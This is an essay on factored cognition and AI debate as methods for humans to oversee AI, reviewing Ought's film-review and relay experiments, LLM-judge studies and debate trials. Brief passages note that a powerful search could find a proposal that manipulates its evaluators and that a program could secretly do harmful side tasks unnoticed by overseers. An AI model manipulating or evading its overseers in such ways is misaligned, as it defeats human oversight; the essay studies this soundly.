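Christiano was answering an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies between paragraphs, Yudkowsky imagines workers who live for one day. They start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses information about curvature. No everyday metaphor explains the method well enough to someone without calculus, so he expects the workers to end up running a larger program that none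 of them understands.

The workers would do much better as judges. Suppose the claim is that the derivative of x³ is 3x². Someone who has just learned algebra can check that

((x + h)³ − x³) / h = 3x² + 3xh + h²

and can see that the last two terms shrink to nothing as *h* does. He needn't know what derivatives are for. Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, made the same point with a proof in linear algebra. He split it into seven claims, one of which was that λ² + λ + 1 equals (λ + ½)² + ¾, and only two of the seven required an explanation of the subject's special concepts. He concluded that following arguments takes a bounded set of skills, and that nothing similar holds for finding them.

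One of those two claims was that the other six together establish the result. As with the list of callers, the judge needs the most background to assess how the parts fit together. Formalising a subject also doesn't settle whether the formal statement matches the real problem, and Christiano's reply does not cover knowledge that nobody has formalised.

### Ramanujan and the house numbers

In *Intuition* (2020), Harth quotes an objection that Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised on a podcast. Shah thought flashes of intuition would be the hard cases for factored cognition. His example was the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who could hear a hard problem and give the answer at once. When asked how, Ramanujan said he had realised the answer should be a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then had the answer.

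Shah seems to be describing a well-known story from 1914, in which a friend read Ramanujan a magazine puzzle. On a street of between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1, a man lives in a house where the numbers on one side add up to the same total as those on the other. The answer is house 204 of 288. Hardly anyone could find it as Ramanujan did, but a crowd can check it by addition:

1 + 2 + … + 203 = 20,706 and 205 + 206 + … + 288 = 20,706

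Different people can add up different stretches of the street. The crowd can confirm that there is no other answer by checking the 451 possible street lengths one by one.

Christiano replied to examples like this that a brute-force search can, at least in principle, replace the flash of insight. Then only the evaluation of a proposed solution has to break down into small pieces. He added that a powerful search might also find a proposal that manipulates its evaluators, so the evaluation has to be secure.

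That is a good answer for solving problems, but it settles little about judging claims, because there evaluation is the task itself. In 1916 Ramanujan conjectured a limit on the size of the terms in a certain sequence, and Pierre Deligne proved it only in 1974. Until then, people could test as many terms as they liked, but a judge asked whether the limit always holds would have needed a proof that nobody had found. In a debate, a strong debater might find such a proof for the judge.

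Evaluation can also be harder than it looks. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run the program to see whether it works, but it is much harder to verify that it does nothing else, such as making the computer's memory emit mobile-phone signals. Christiano hoped that a smarter overseer with some insight into the system's thinking could detect such side effects, and he called this a hard problem.

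### Too much to hand over

A commenter known as Vaniver doubted that short-lived workers can pass scientific work to one another at all. In some calculations, everything the next worker needs fits on one page. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan under constraints, keeps its whole state in one table of numbers. But someone searching for a new idea also remembers where she has looked, what she thought of it, and how one attempt bears on another, which Vaniver called a "wide" state. He could imagine a scientist who spends her week absorbing all the work so far and is then replaced by another who does the same.

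A simple model shows when this happens. Let *T* be the hours each worker has, *R* the hours needed to take in the earlier work, and *W* the hours of new work to be done. The total is then

W × T / (T − R)

If *R* is 8 and *W* is 40, workers with 40 hours each need 50 hours in all. Workers with 16 hours need 80, and workers with 9 hours need 360. Workers with 8 hours never finish, because reading the handover takes their whole shift.

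In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano asked another critic whether 100,000 scientists, each thinking for a week in turn, really couldn't replicate one scientist thinking for a year. The critic thought they probably could, but expected scientists with ten minutes each to fail unless they acted as "human transistors". Christiano could imagine someone doubting that a week each would be enough for problems that need unusual creativity or complex concepts, or if each person received less than 100 bits of information.

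He also disputed that anyone has to take in the whole state. Workers could each be responsible for one part of a theory, and others could consult them. If two lines of work are relevant to each other, a worker on one can have the other run again from the start. The full process would be absurdly slow, but nobody would ever run it, since training uses only small pieces of it. He called it an open question whether dividing up the state works, and asked for examples of scientific understanding that could not be divided.

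When knowledge is divided among judges, each can accept a claim that their combined knowledge rules out. Suppose one judge knows only that x + y = 10, another knows only that x − y = 4, and the claim is that x = 6. The first can accept it with y = 4, and the second with y = 2. The claim is false, because the two equations together give x = 7. The judges will discover this if they compare their values of *y*, but somebody has to think of asking them to. Thinking of the right comparison is easy with two equations and much harder with a thousand half-remembered facts about a program.

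In a more recent exchange about having simulated researchers oversee one another, a critic restated the objection in terms of computation: some calculations hardly speed up when many workers share them, and workers who act in sequence must still pass everything through a narrow channel. The first point concerns speed, which Christiano had already agreed to sacrifice. The critic assumed the second without proving it. The proposer replied that the scheme was only an illustration and that he did not expect it to scale efficiently.

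Unlike Vaniver's scientist, a judge needs only the part of the state that bears on his claim, but someone still has to pick out that part. Debate researchers now allow more space for it than low-bandwidth oversight would, and in Li and colleagues' protocol the final claim may be as long as the original question.

### Steps whose workings are hidden

Harth doubts that intuition is a separate way of thinking. When someone catches a ball, his brain does something like a physics calculation that he never notices. When he reads 8 × 5, the answer 40 just appears. A conjecture may strike a mathematician as true two minutes before she finds a short proof, so the proof is not why she believed it. On Harth's account, people speak of intuition when they cannot explain afterwards how they reached a result, but nearly all mental steps are hidden in the same way. He calls these steps primitives, a term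 borrowed from another researcher. Experts have larger primitives, so a chess master can see at once how promising a position is.

Hidden steps need not trouble a checker who has the mathematician's two-minute proof. Only results that nobody can explain afterwards cause difficulty.

Nobody can break a primitive into smaller steps, so Harth thinks factored cognition can either help people acquire new primitives or manage with those they already have. New primitives usually come from talent and long experience, perhaps thousands of hours, so a worker who has only an hour cannot acquire them. Other workers cannot pass them on either, because they communicate only through text. A tree of such workers, however large, therefore lacks the primitives that one person would acquire by thinking for years.

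This is convincing for skills that people can learn only from many examples, but less convincing as a general rule about judging. Biederman and Shiffrar's page of instructions let novices judge photographs of chicks as well as professionals did, without giving them the professionals' primitive.

Christiano reported a similar experience with pictures after playing three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about an image that the judge cannot see. One debater says the image shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then that two lines meeting at 60 degrees mark off the left ear, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. He believed the honest side could win quite easily. But both sides in that game could name the features they were arguing about, whereas nobody could name the feature in the glimpsed mammograms, so an honest debater would have had nothing to point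 to.

### An expert at the leaves

Harth allows that the human in the tree could be an expert from the start. The tree would then begin with a good set of primitives, though it still could not add many. This matters for judging because an expert does not need the claim broken down as far. If forty strangers each judge one caller and are each independently right 99 per cent of the time, all forty are right only 67 per cent of the time. A maintainer who is right about the whole claim 90 per cent of the time would be a better judge than the forty together, unless a well-informed opponent can direct the strangers to the one caller that matters.

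An expert who reads enough to use her skill also reads enough to be manipulated, so this arrangement gives up the protection Christiano wanted. He left room for a compromise in which the system consults human experts as outside sources and learns how far to trust them. The maintainer would then give evidence instead of a verdict. A judge could weigh her evidence by her record in earlier cases, though he still could not check it himself.

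Experts cannot help with questions so new that nobody has years of practice with them. Christiano hoped that people without the relevant expertise could learn to divide up such work. In 2018 he thought there was a good chance of seeing convincing demonstrations within one or two years, on tasks like designing Hessian-free optimisation. Two years later, a reader asked whether they had appeared. He replied that he thought not, and that progress had been reasonable but "much slower than I had hoped". In January 2021 Harth estimated an 85 per cent chance that Ought would fail to show people who did not know the material and had at most 30 minutes each solving a textbook's hardest exercise this way. He was far more hopeful about debate, where the judge only has to follow an argument somebody else has found.

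## What happened when judges saw only fragments?

In January 2020, a year before Harth made his estimate about textbook exercises, Ought published its experiment with film reviews. Participants had the easier task of judging arguments that someone else had built. The experiment is probably still the most direct test of whether people can judge a leaf claim without seeing the material behind it.

### Film reviews in small pieces

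For each trial, an expert read a randomly chosen film review and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent confident that the claim was true or that it was false. They then argued for the claim, even if they thought it was false, supporting it with subclaims and supporting the subclaims with quotations. A second expert read the same review and tried to undermine each step using only quotations.

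Participants judged each step without seeing the review or the other steps. Some read the main claim, its subclaims and the rebuttal, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others read one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. The quotations on each side ran to about 200 characters (roughly 35 words), while a whole review might have 5,000.

Ought collected 2,722 judgements and analysed 49 trees, 24 arguing for true claims and 25 for false ones. The full trees, which had about four steps each, received 1,552 of the judgements. The rest concerned two simpler versions of the same arguments, one with only the claim and one with quotations but no subclaims.

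At least four people judged every step, and Ought combined their answers with two adjustable numbers, a percentile *p* and a threshold *t*. If four people put a step at 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5. Writing Qₚ(*i*) for the *p*-th percentile of the judgements on step *i*, the rule was:

accept the main claim if min over steps *i* of Qₚ(*i*) > *t*

The weakest step therefore decided the fate of the whole tree.

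### A result that depends on two settings

| What participants saw | Percentile and threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 72nd, 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim and quotations | 30th, 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Single steps of the full tree | 1st, 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| The same, other settings | 1st, 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| The same, other settings | 25th, 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
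| The same, other settings | 50th, 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

At its best setting, the full-tree method accepted eleven claims, ten of them true, and wrongly rejected the other fourteen true ones. Its precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) was therefore 10/11, and its recall (the share of true claims it accepted) was 10/24. It judged 34 of the 49 claims correctly, while rejecting every claim unread would have been correct for 25.

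Ought chose the settings in the first three rows after seeing the data, to get the highest recall that kept precision above 0.80. The results for bare claims suggest how much this fitting can inflate accuracy. Participants who saw only a bare claim gave a median estimate of 50 per cent for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they were right on 20 of 51. Fitted settings still produced an accuracy of 0.55 from these answers. The sample of 49 trees is also small. An accuracy of 0.69 has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, even before allowing for the fitting, and two more false acceptances would have lowered the precision from 0.91 to 0.77.

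The best setting relied on the most sceptical participant. The 1st percentile of seven or eight judgements is almost the lowest of them, so a tree passed only if hardly any of its 32 or so judgements fell below 23 per cent. This worked because the participants were credulous. Their average estimate was above 50 per cent for most steps, even where the expert thought the claim was false.

A rule of this kind gets harsher as more people judge. Suppose each judge of a sound step has a 2 per cent chance of giving a very low estimate by mistake. A true claim then survives 32 judgements about 52 per cent of the time, but 64 only about 27 per cent of the time. Asking more people would require new settings, which would be hard to choose using the 49 trees.

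People who saw only fragments did better than chance, but not by a wide or stable margin. Ought could not show that full trees worked better than quotations alone, although some participants who judged full trees had more text to read.

### The activists who were not at school

Ought also went through the trees that the method got wrong, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. At this setting it listed nine false claims that the judges' answers accepted and twelve true claims that they rejected. (The rates in the table imply eight false acceptances, so one tree is unaccounted for.)

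One false claim was that the film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described "a movie about slumming brats". Both "kids" and "brats" could refer to teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. Ought used this example to describe a pattern in which the quotation *q* makes a claim *S* likely and the whole text *t* makes it unlikely:

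P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

Reading the review lowers the claim's odds from better than 3 to 2 in favor to worse than 9 to 1 against, a factor of at least 13.5. The claim therefore plainly fails the condition for being judged in isolation.

The second expert had read the review and knew that the claim was false, but could not find a short quotation to show it. Several remarks in different places suggested that the characters were older. In some trees of this type, a 300-character quotation would have been enough, but in others the relevant remarks were spread across the whole review.

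Yet one of the remarks showed that a member of the group was a college graduate. "One of the group is a college graduate" is 38 characters, well within the limit, but the rules did not let the second expert write it. The missing context was long in its original form, but someone who had understood it could summarize it in a few words. A judge who received only that summary would have had to trust it, so Ought suggested letting rebuttals be claims with their own supporting quotations.

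### Evidence that nobody can quote

The main claim of another tree was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading. Judges accepted the step from these subclaims to the main claim. But none of the subclaims specified that the reviewer was glad about the political statement, and the reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

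Unlike the claim about the activists, this step could be judged without the rest of the review. A careful reader could have noticed the gap from the words on the screen. The second expert could have pointed it out in one sentence of their own, but was limited to quotations, which can contradict a claim but can't show that support for it is missing.

Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false acceptances. Language models show a similar weakness even when they can read everything. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave models the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note about it. They measured how often a model scored a flawed note below an otherwise identical note without the flaw, where guessing gives 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but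 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

Rewording the question and taking votes did not produce usable detection of omissions. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7 per cent of the good ones. Another caught 36.9 per cent, with false alarms on 6.2 per cent. Both versions still require whoever lists the facts to read the whole transcript.

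*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports that models passed 78 to 99 per cent of worked solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required step. Some of those verdicts are defensible, since the models were asked whether the answer followed, and a reader can sometimes work out a deleted step from the others. People may be better than models at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors who reviewed clinical notes caught omissions about as often as other errors. Those doctors knew what a note should contain, whereas Ought's participants had not read about the film and had no similar expectation of what an argument about it should contain.

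### Praise without a sentence of praise

The method rejected some true claims that depended on the tone of a passage. One film review describes the hostility that Ruth, a decent woman, meets every day. She puts up with an elderly racist at her nursing home job, a truck belches smoke ahead of her in a traffic jam, and a stranger in a bar spoils the plot of the book she is reading. No sentence states that the film is good, but Ought's researchers read the whole paragraph as positive.

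The paragraph has four sentences and about 750 characters, nearly four times the limit for quotations. From any one sentence, a judge would mostly learn that the film contains unpleasant people. Similarly, each patch of a mammogram carried a weak signal compared with the whole image. But judging the review takes no special training, because most fluent readers can sense a reviewer's attitude from a paragraph.

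The reader's sense of tone may well be tacit. If asked for reasons, she might say that the reviewer takes Ruth's side and describes Ruth's troubles with relish, but a judge who saw only one sentence could not confirm either point. He would not need her reasons if he could read the paragraph himself. Ought expected larger trees to handle such nuances but did not test this. A simpler test would be to raise the limit to 1,000 characters and see whether the errors disappear.

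### What kind of error was it?

Ought listed every reason that seemed to have contributed substantially to an error, so most trees appear under several reasons. The third column adds a classification by what would have had to change for the judge to succeed.

| Reason | Trees | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Judges overlooked missing evidence | 8 of 9 false acceptances | Restricted format: the rebuttal could only quote |
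| Single steps were too complicated | 8 of 9 | Skill in weighing wording, perhaps teachable |
| Quotations were ambiguous or figurative | 3 of 9 | Long context, made worse by the format |
| The second expert chose poor rebuttals | 2 of 9 | Expert's mistake |
| The main claim was not clearly false | 3 of 9 | Unreliable answer key |
| Evidence for the claim was ambiguous or indirect | 6 of 12 false rejections | Long context, with some tacit skill in reading tone |
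| The first expert built the tree badly | 8 of 12 | Expert's mistake |
| It was unclear whether the main claim was true | 5 of 12 | Unreliable answer key |

Much of the trouble came from the claims and arguments the judges were given. In eight of the 21 trees, the main claim was doubtful, so the judges may sometimes have been right to disagree with the expert. Indirect evidence was the only listed reason for just one of the twelve false rejections. The other five trees with indirect evidence also had an ambiguous claim, a doubtful answer or a badly built argument.

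Tacit skill is the best candidate for what judges lacked in the second row. They had to weigh a rebuttal against a subclaim and notice fine differences in phrasing. Ought proposed practice, feedback and smaller steps as remedies but tried none of them, so nobody knows whether instructions would have been enough. For the two kinds of long context, judges already had the necessary skill and lacked only the text.

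These proportions should not be applied to other subjects. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment and were told to write claims that suited small trees. Some participants also judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought excluded answers from people who said this had affected them. Above all, no group of ordinary participants read the whole review. Such a group might also have disagreed with the experts, so we can't say how many errors isolation caused.

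### Ten minutes each

In an earlier Ought experiment, people did see the overall task but had only ten minutes each. Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, describe how 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles that need both mathematical insight and a working program. An easy example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player read the puzzle, made notes in a shared document and wrote some code. After ten minutes, a new player who had not seen the puzzle, notes or code before took over.

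Between September and November 2018 the players started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours over about 290 turns, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The comparison is rough, because 15 of the puzzles had chains of five players or fewer, and Goldhaber and Evans thought that players might improve with practice. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone.

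One participant later said that when he took over a puzzle, he sometimes found ten pages listing everything previous players had tried, with no clear next step, and reading them used up his entire turn. In the earlier model of handovers, his reading time equalled his working time, so the puzzle could not advance no matter how many players followed him. Some players tried to help their successors by crossing out dead ends and labelling notes, and others spent whole turns tidying the document.

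He made the most progress when somebody had written down a task that needed no knowledge of the puzzle. In one puzzle about prime numbers, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which he could do in ten minutes. Whoever wrote that instruction had understood enough of the puzzle to see that a fast test would help, so the later player could follow it without understanding the puzzle himself.

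The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code. The line wrongly set the first digit of a number to "False" in a record of its digits. Players could see the line and could have stated the correction in a few words, but to find the mistake they had to know both what the puzzle required and how the program worked. Each player who built on the inherited line in effect accepted the claim that the existing code was sound. The notes did not list which parts anyone had checked.

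Longer explanations do not always help. Goldhaber and Evans cite research in which people took turns improving a tool and could pass only limited information to the next person. When someone passed on a theory of how the tool worked, the next person sometimes did worse, perhaps because she stopped experimenting too soon.

These failures can all be explained without assuming that some knowledge is impossible to state. The players didn't have a good selection of what earlier players knew, or enough time to make one. Goldhaber later said the experiment had not been particularly informative about factored cognition, because nobody could tell whether to blame the puzzles, the teams or the software.

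### Language models answer one question at a time

Researchers can isolate language models more strictly than people, because a model starts each conversation with no memory of the others. An early comparison, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), used a model from the Claude 1.3 generation, which newer systems have long since replaced. The model answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections, on subjects such as elementary science and common misconceptions.

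In one condition, the model reasoned step by step before answering. In another, it wrote subquestions and answered them in order, with the original question and its earlier subquestions and answers still visible. In the isolated condition, it answered each subquestion in a fresh conversation that contained neither the original question nor the other subquestions. For example, to find out whether one band formed before another, it asked separately when each band formed. In a final step, the model read the original question together with all the answers.

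Accuracy was 86.0 per cent with ordinary reasoning, 85.6 per cent when the model answered subquestions in one conversation, and 81.8 per cent when it answered each subquestion in isolation. Isolating the subquestions lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points on each of the four collections compared with answering them together. Some subquestions made no sense on their own, and the model sometimes asked the same unanswerable one again instead of fixing it.

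Radhakrishnan and colleagues accepted this lower accuracy because they wanted the written reasoning to reflect how the model reached its answer. They tested this by adding misleading context, a wrong answer suggested by the user. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points with ordinary reasoning and by 29.1 points with subquestions in one conversation, but by only 9.2 points with isolated subquestions. Subtracting these losses leaves accuracies of about 65, 57 and 73 per cent, so the isolated method was the most accurate of the three with the suggestion, though it had been the least accurate without it.

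### A tax on missing context

The isolated condition in that study both split the work into separate calls to the model and hid the original question. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed only what information each call received. They had 21 openly available models solve mathematics problems in several stages. In one version, each later stage was given only the previous stage's output, while in the other, every stage was also given the original problem. They call the difference in accuracy the decomposition tax.

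In the main comparisons, hiding the problem from later stages lowered the share of problems solved by as much as 40.5 percentage points. On one set of 200 problems, gemma-3-12B solved 15.0 per cent when later stages could not see the problem, 55.5 per cent when they could, and 79.5 per cent when it worked in a single call. A newer model from the same family, gemma-4-12B, still lost 37.0 points when the problem was hidden. Across all the comparisons in which a single call was clearly better than the isolated stages, showing the problem again closed a median of 63 per cent of the gap. The rest of the gap came from splitting the work, even with the problem visible.

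Extra text alone did not help. The models gained nothing when Bu and colleagues replaced nearly all the words of the problem with blanks, and almost nothing when they showed half of the words. A judge with half of the relevant context may therefore do little better than one with none if the missing half contains what connects the rest.

Most of the tax arose where the first stage had to condense the problem into a list of "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". In an invented example, Anna has 13 apples, three more than twice as many as Ben. The list might be "13, three more, twice; how many does Ben have?" Someone who never saw the problem could reasonably double 13 and add 3 to get 29, but the correct answer is 5. When Bu and colleagues prompted the first stage of a three-stage version to keep "every relationship stated between them" as well, gemma-3-12B's tax fell from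 36.5 points to 7.0. So most of what the later stages lacked was easy to write down, and the first stage had left it out because its instructions didn't require it.

These were mathematics problems, which have exact answers and contain everything a solver needs. On a simpler task without mathematics, the loss was smaller in all four comparisons, though these covered only two models. None of the models had more than 24 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much the strongest current systems would lose. The models also had to solve the problems, whereas a judge assesses a proposed answer.

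Studies of checking have mixed results, as did the earlier studies of splitting claims. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made verification worse, mainly because some questions led the model away from the central fact. Akhter and colleagues found that splitting raised scores by 6.3 points out of 100 on a collection where each piece had its own evidence, and lowered them by 6.7 on another where it did not.

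By contrast, *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that models found more errors in mathematical arguments when they checked each step against only the premises it used. This helped because irrelevant material distracts these models. But identifying the premises of each step required access to the earlier steps. The list of premises can also be complete in mathematics, unlike in claims about a live program.

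### Do people use the context they get?

Human judges who are given more text may not use it. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared people who rated translated segments in isolation, in their proper document, or in a jumbled document made of unrelated segments. Raters averaged 76 seconds on a segment in isolation, 61 seconds on one in its proper document, and 56 seconds on one in a jumbled document. Both kinds of surrounding text seem to have made them work faster, though they would probably have slowed down in the proper document if context had mainly given them more to think about.

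People who read proper documents agreed least about single segments but most about whole documents, though their agreement on whole documents was still only 0.19, where 1 is perfect. Perhaps each reader noticed different things but formed a similar overall impression. The study cannot confirm this, because agreement does not measure how people use context. The result suggests that a judge who gets the whole document may become harder to predict on single claims, which matters if an overseer has only one judge per claim.

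### Claims that need specialist training

Ought's judges needed only ordinary reading ability. The players in its relay experiment were programmers, but they wrote solutions rather than judging claims. The answers to the mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions did not require practiced judgment. Fox and colleagues chose a specialist subject, but their judges were language models that could read the whole transcript. The translation raters had to know two languages, but their agreement does not show whose ratings were right.

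None of this work tells us how well a pathologist would judge "these cells are abnormal" from a small piece of a slide, or whether the maintainer could judge the claim about the empty list from its text alone. She might do well, because she would bring the missing context with her. A stranger might do badly even with every file open in front of him. To separate these possibilities, an experiment would need four groups:

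| | Isolated claim | Whole material |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | A | B |
| Specialist | C | D |

If the letters stand for accuracy, D − C is how much accuracy a specialist loses by judging a claim in isolation, and D − B is how much less accurate a stranger is than a specialist after both have read everything. Ought measured only A and used the judgments of experts in position D as its answer key. That is tolerable for film reviews, where most readers can check the expert. In a specialist field, the answers would have to come from later events, as in the proposed test of the maintainer's notes, because otherwise the experts' mistaken intuitions would count as correct.

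## Can opposing debaters give an outsider the background a claim needs?

In Ought's experiment, an opponent who had read the whole film review could reply only with quotations. A full debate removes that restriction. Supporters of debate say the judge need not know what context is missing, because one of the debaters will gain by pointing it out. But the judge must also be able to use what the debaters say, and it isn't obvious that an outsider can.

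### Two experts who disagree

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can justifiably trust one of two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject that he would rely on, and no time to become an expert. Goldman divides the experts' statements into exoteric ones, whose truth the novice may be able to establish, and esoteric ones, whose truth he can't. Some esoteric statements contain words he doesn't know, such as "functor", while he understands others but can't assess them. The claim about the empty list is esoteric to a stranger even though he knows every word in it.

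A novice has direct justification for a conclusion if he can see that the premises are true and that they support it. Goldman thought this would be hard because much of an expert's argument is esoteric, and the two experts will usually disagree about how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. The novice also tends not to know the facts that would undermine that support, or the further facts that would restore it.

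A novice may do better by judging the arguers. Suppose one expert rebuts all the evidence that the other offers, and the other never offers a rebuttal. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but he has some reason to think that the first expert knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman called this indirect justification and considered it inconclusive. He trusted quick and smooth replies even less, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

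Goldman listed four more things a novice can consider: whether other experts agree, what credentials each side has, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. Agreement counts for little if the other experts merely repeat what someone told them, like the followers of a guru.

Most of this help disappears when the debaters are two copies of one AI model. They have the same training and the same record, and each is trying to win. Since both know the same things, the judge can treat the better performance as evidence of truth only by assuming that the true side is easier to defend, which is the assumption behind debate. The strength of that evidence depends on how often each side can meet every objection, which has to be measured. If a debater with the true answer does so in 80 per cent of debates, a debater with a false answer does so in 40 per cent, and the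 two results are independent, then when only one debater has met every objection, the odds are 6 to 1 that this debater has the true answer (0.8 × 0.6 against 0.4 × 0.2). If practice raises the false side's figure to 80 per cent, the odds are even.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that Goldman and his successors chose to assess the experts because novices are unlikely to be able to settle the issue themselves. Debate researchers hope that novices can settle it if the debaters keep dividing the dispute into smaller ones. In Goldman's terms, this requires that every esoteric dispute can end in exoteric statements and that novices can follow each step.

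### Fluency without practice

Harry Collins and his colleague Robert Evans are more hopeful, at least about patient outsiders. They argue that someone can learn to understand a field by talking with its members, without practising it. They call this interactional expertise, and Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes it as fluency in the specialists' language.

Collins tested the idea on himself. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions, and Collins and another physicist in the field answered them. The rules excluded mathematical questions. Nine other physicists then read both sets of unsigned answers, knowing that Collins had written one. Seven could not tell which was his, and two thought he was the physicist. According to *Faking it for physicists* (2006), he had by then studied these physicists for more than 30 years. Collins writes in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning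 gravitational wave physics* (2016) that from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including sociologists.

So an outsider can acquire a specialist's background through conversation, but a judge in a debate has minutes or hours for it.

A second test, in 2015, shows more about judging. Nine people answered eight new questions, and several groups marked the answers without names. Each answer could earn up to four points, for a maximum of 32:

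| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

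The markers all had the same short texts. The specialists marked good answers ten points higher than weak ones, but the social scientists in the third column gave everyone nearly the same mark. Two physicists from other specialties, at another university, did little better. They gave the specialists' answers an average of 22 and everyone else's, including Collins's, 18, and one of them marked almost at random. The social scientists who knew Collins's work came closer to the specialists' marks than these two physicists. Knowing something of the field may help a judge more than general scientific training, though two markers per group is far too few to be sure.

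Collins also made a mistake on the test. One question was which disturbances a detector avoids by being underground. Collins was sure he was right and the physicists were wrong. He remembered that wind changes the density of the air, which slightly changes the air's pull on the detector's mirrors. But during the years when he had less contact with the field, physicists had concluded that tiny seismic ripples in the ground matter more. An opponent in a debate could have corrected him in a sentence, and Collins says he already knew enough to fill all his technical gaps in a short conversation.

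Collins found it much harder to replace his knowledge of whom to take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper linking gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost credibility. Nothing in the text reveals this, and in 2015 the paper still passed the automatic screening of the main online archive for physics. When Collins read the physicists' emails that September, he knew only about 20 of the 45 senders and often couldn't tell how much weight a remark deserved. Insiders use the indirect evidence that Goldman recommends to novices, but they spend years learning to read it. A debater could tell the judge that nobody trusts Weber, but the judge would then have to decide whether to trust the debater.

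### Debates about a hidden text

Between 2022 and 2024, several experiments tested debate with human judges on questions about a long story or article. The debaters had the text, while the judge saw little or none of it. Debates of one or two turns did not help. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which used longer debates between people, judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when a single adviser argued for one answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), which used AI debaters, human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without debate.

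These judges already knew how to read a story but lacked its text, which the debaters could quote, and software could confirm that a quotation was genuine. The experiments show that opponents can find the lines that matter in something too long for the judge to read, as a debater might find the callers in the program's files. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. That suggests some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from checking it better.

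### Outsiders and scientific claims

Two more recent studies used claims from science and medicine. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. The judges gave a first verdict, questioned either two copies of the model GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single copy acting as an adviser, and then gave a final verdict. The single adviser argued for the right answer half of the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with a single adviser.

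In sessions with a single adviser, judges changed their answer 75 per cent of the time when the adviser correctly contradicted them and 51 per cent of the time when the adviser wrongly did so. True claims were therefore easier to argue for, but having an opponent still helped some judges keep a right answer. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a right answer in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with one adviser.

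Most of these judges had lived through the pandemic and knew something about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten topics that fewer people follow, such as mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes. For each topic they wrote a true and a false general belief and ten pairs of specific statements. In each pair, the false statement fitted the false belief. For example, someone who thinks that no aircraft can reliably fly faster than sound will more easily believe the false statement that the United States merely funded research into supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s than the true statement that it banned them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge read at most about 600 words.

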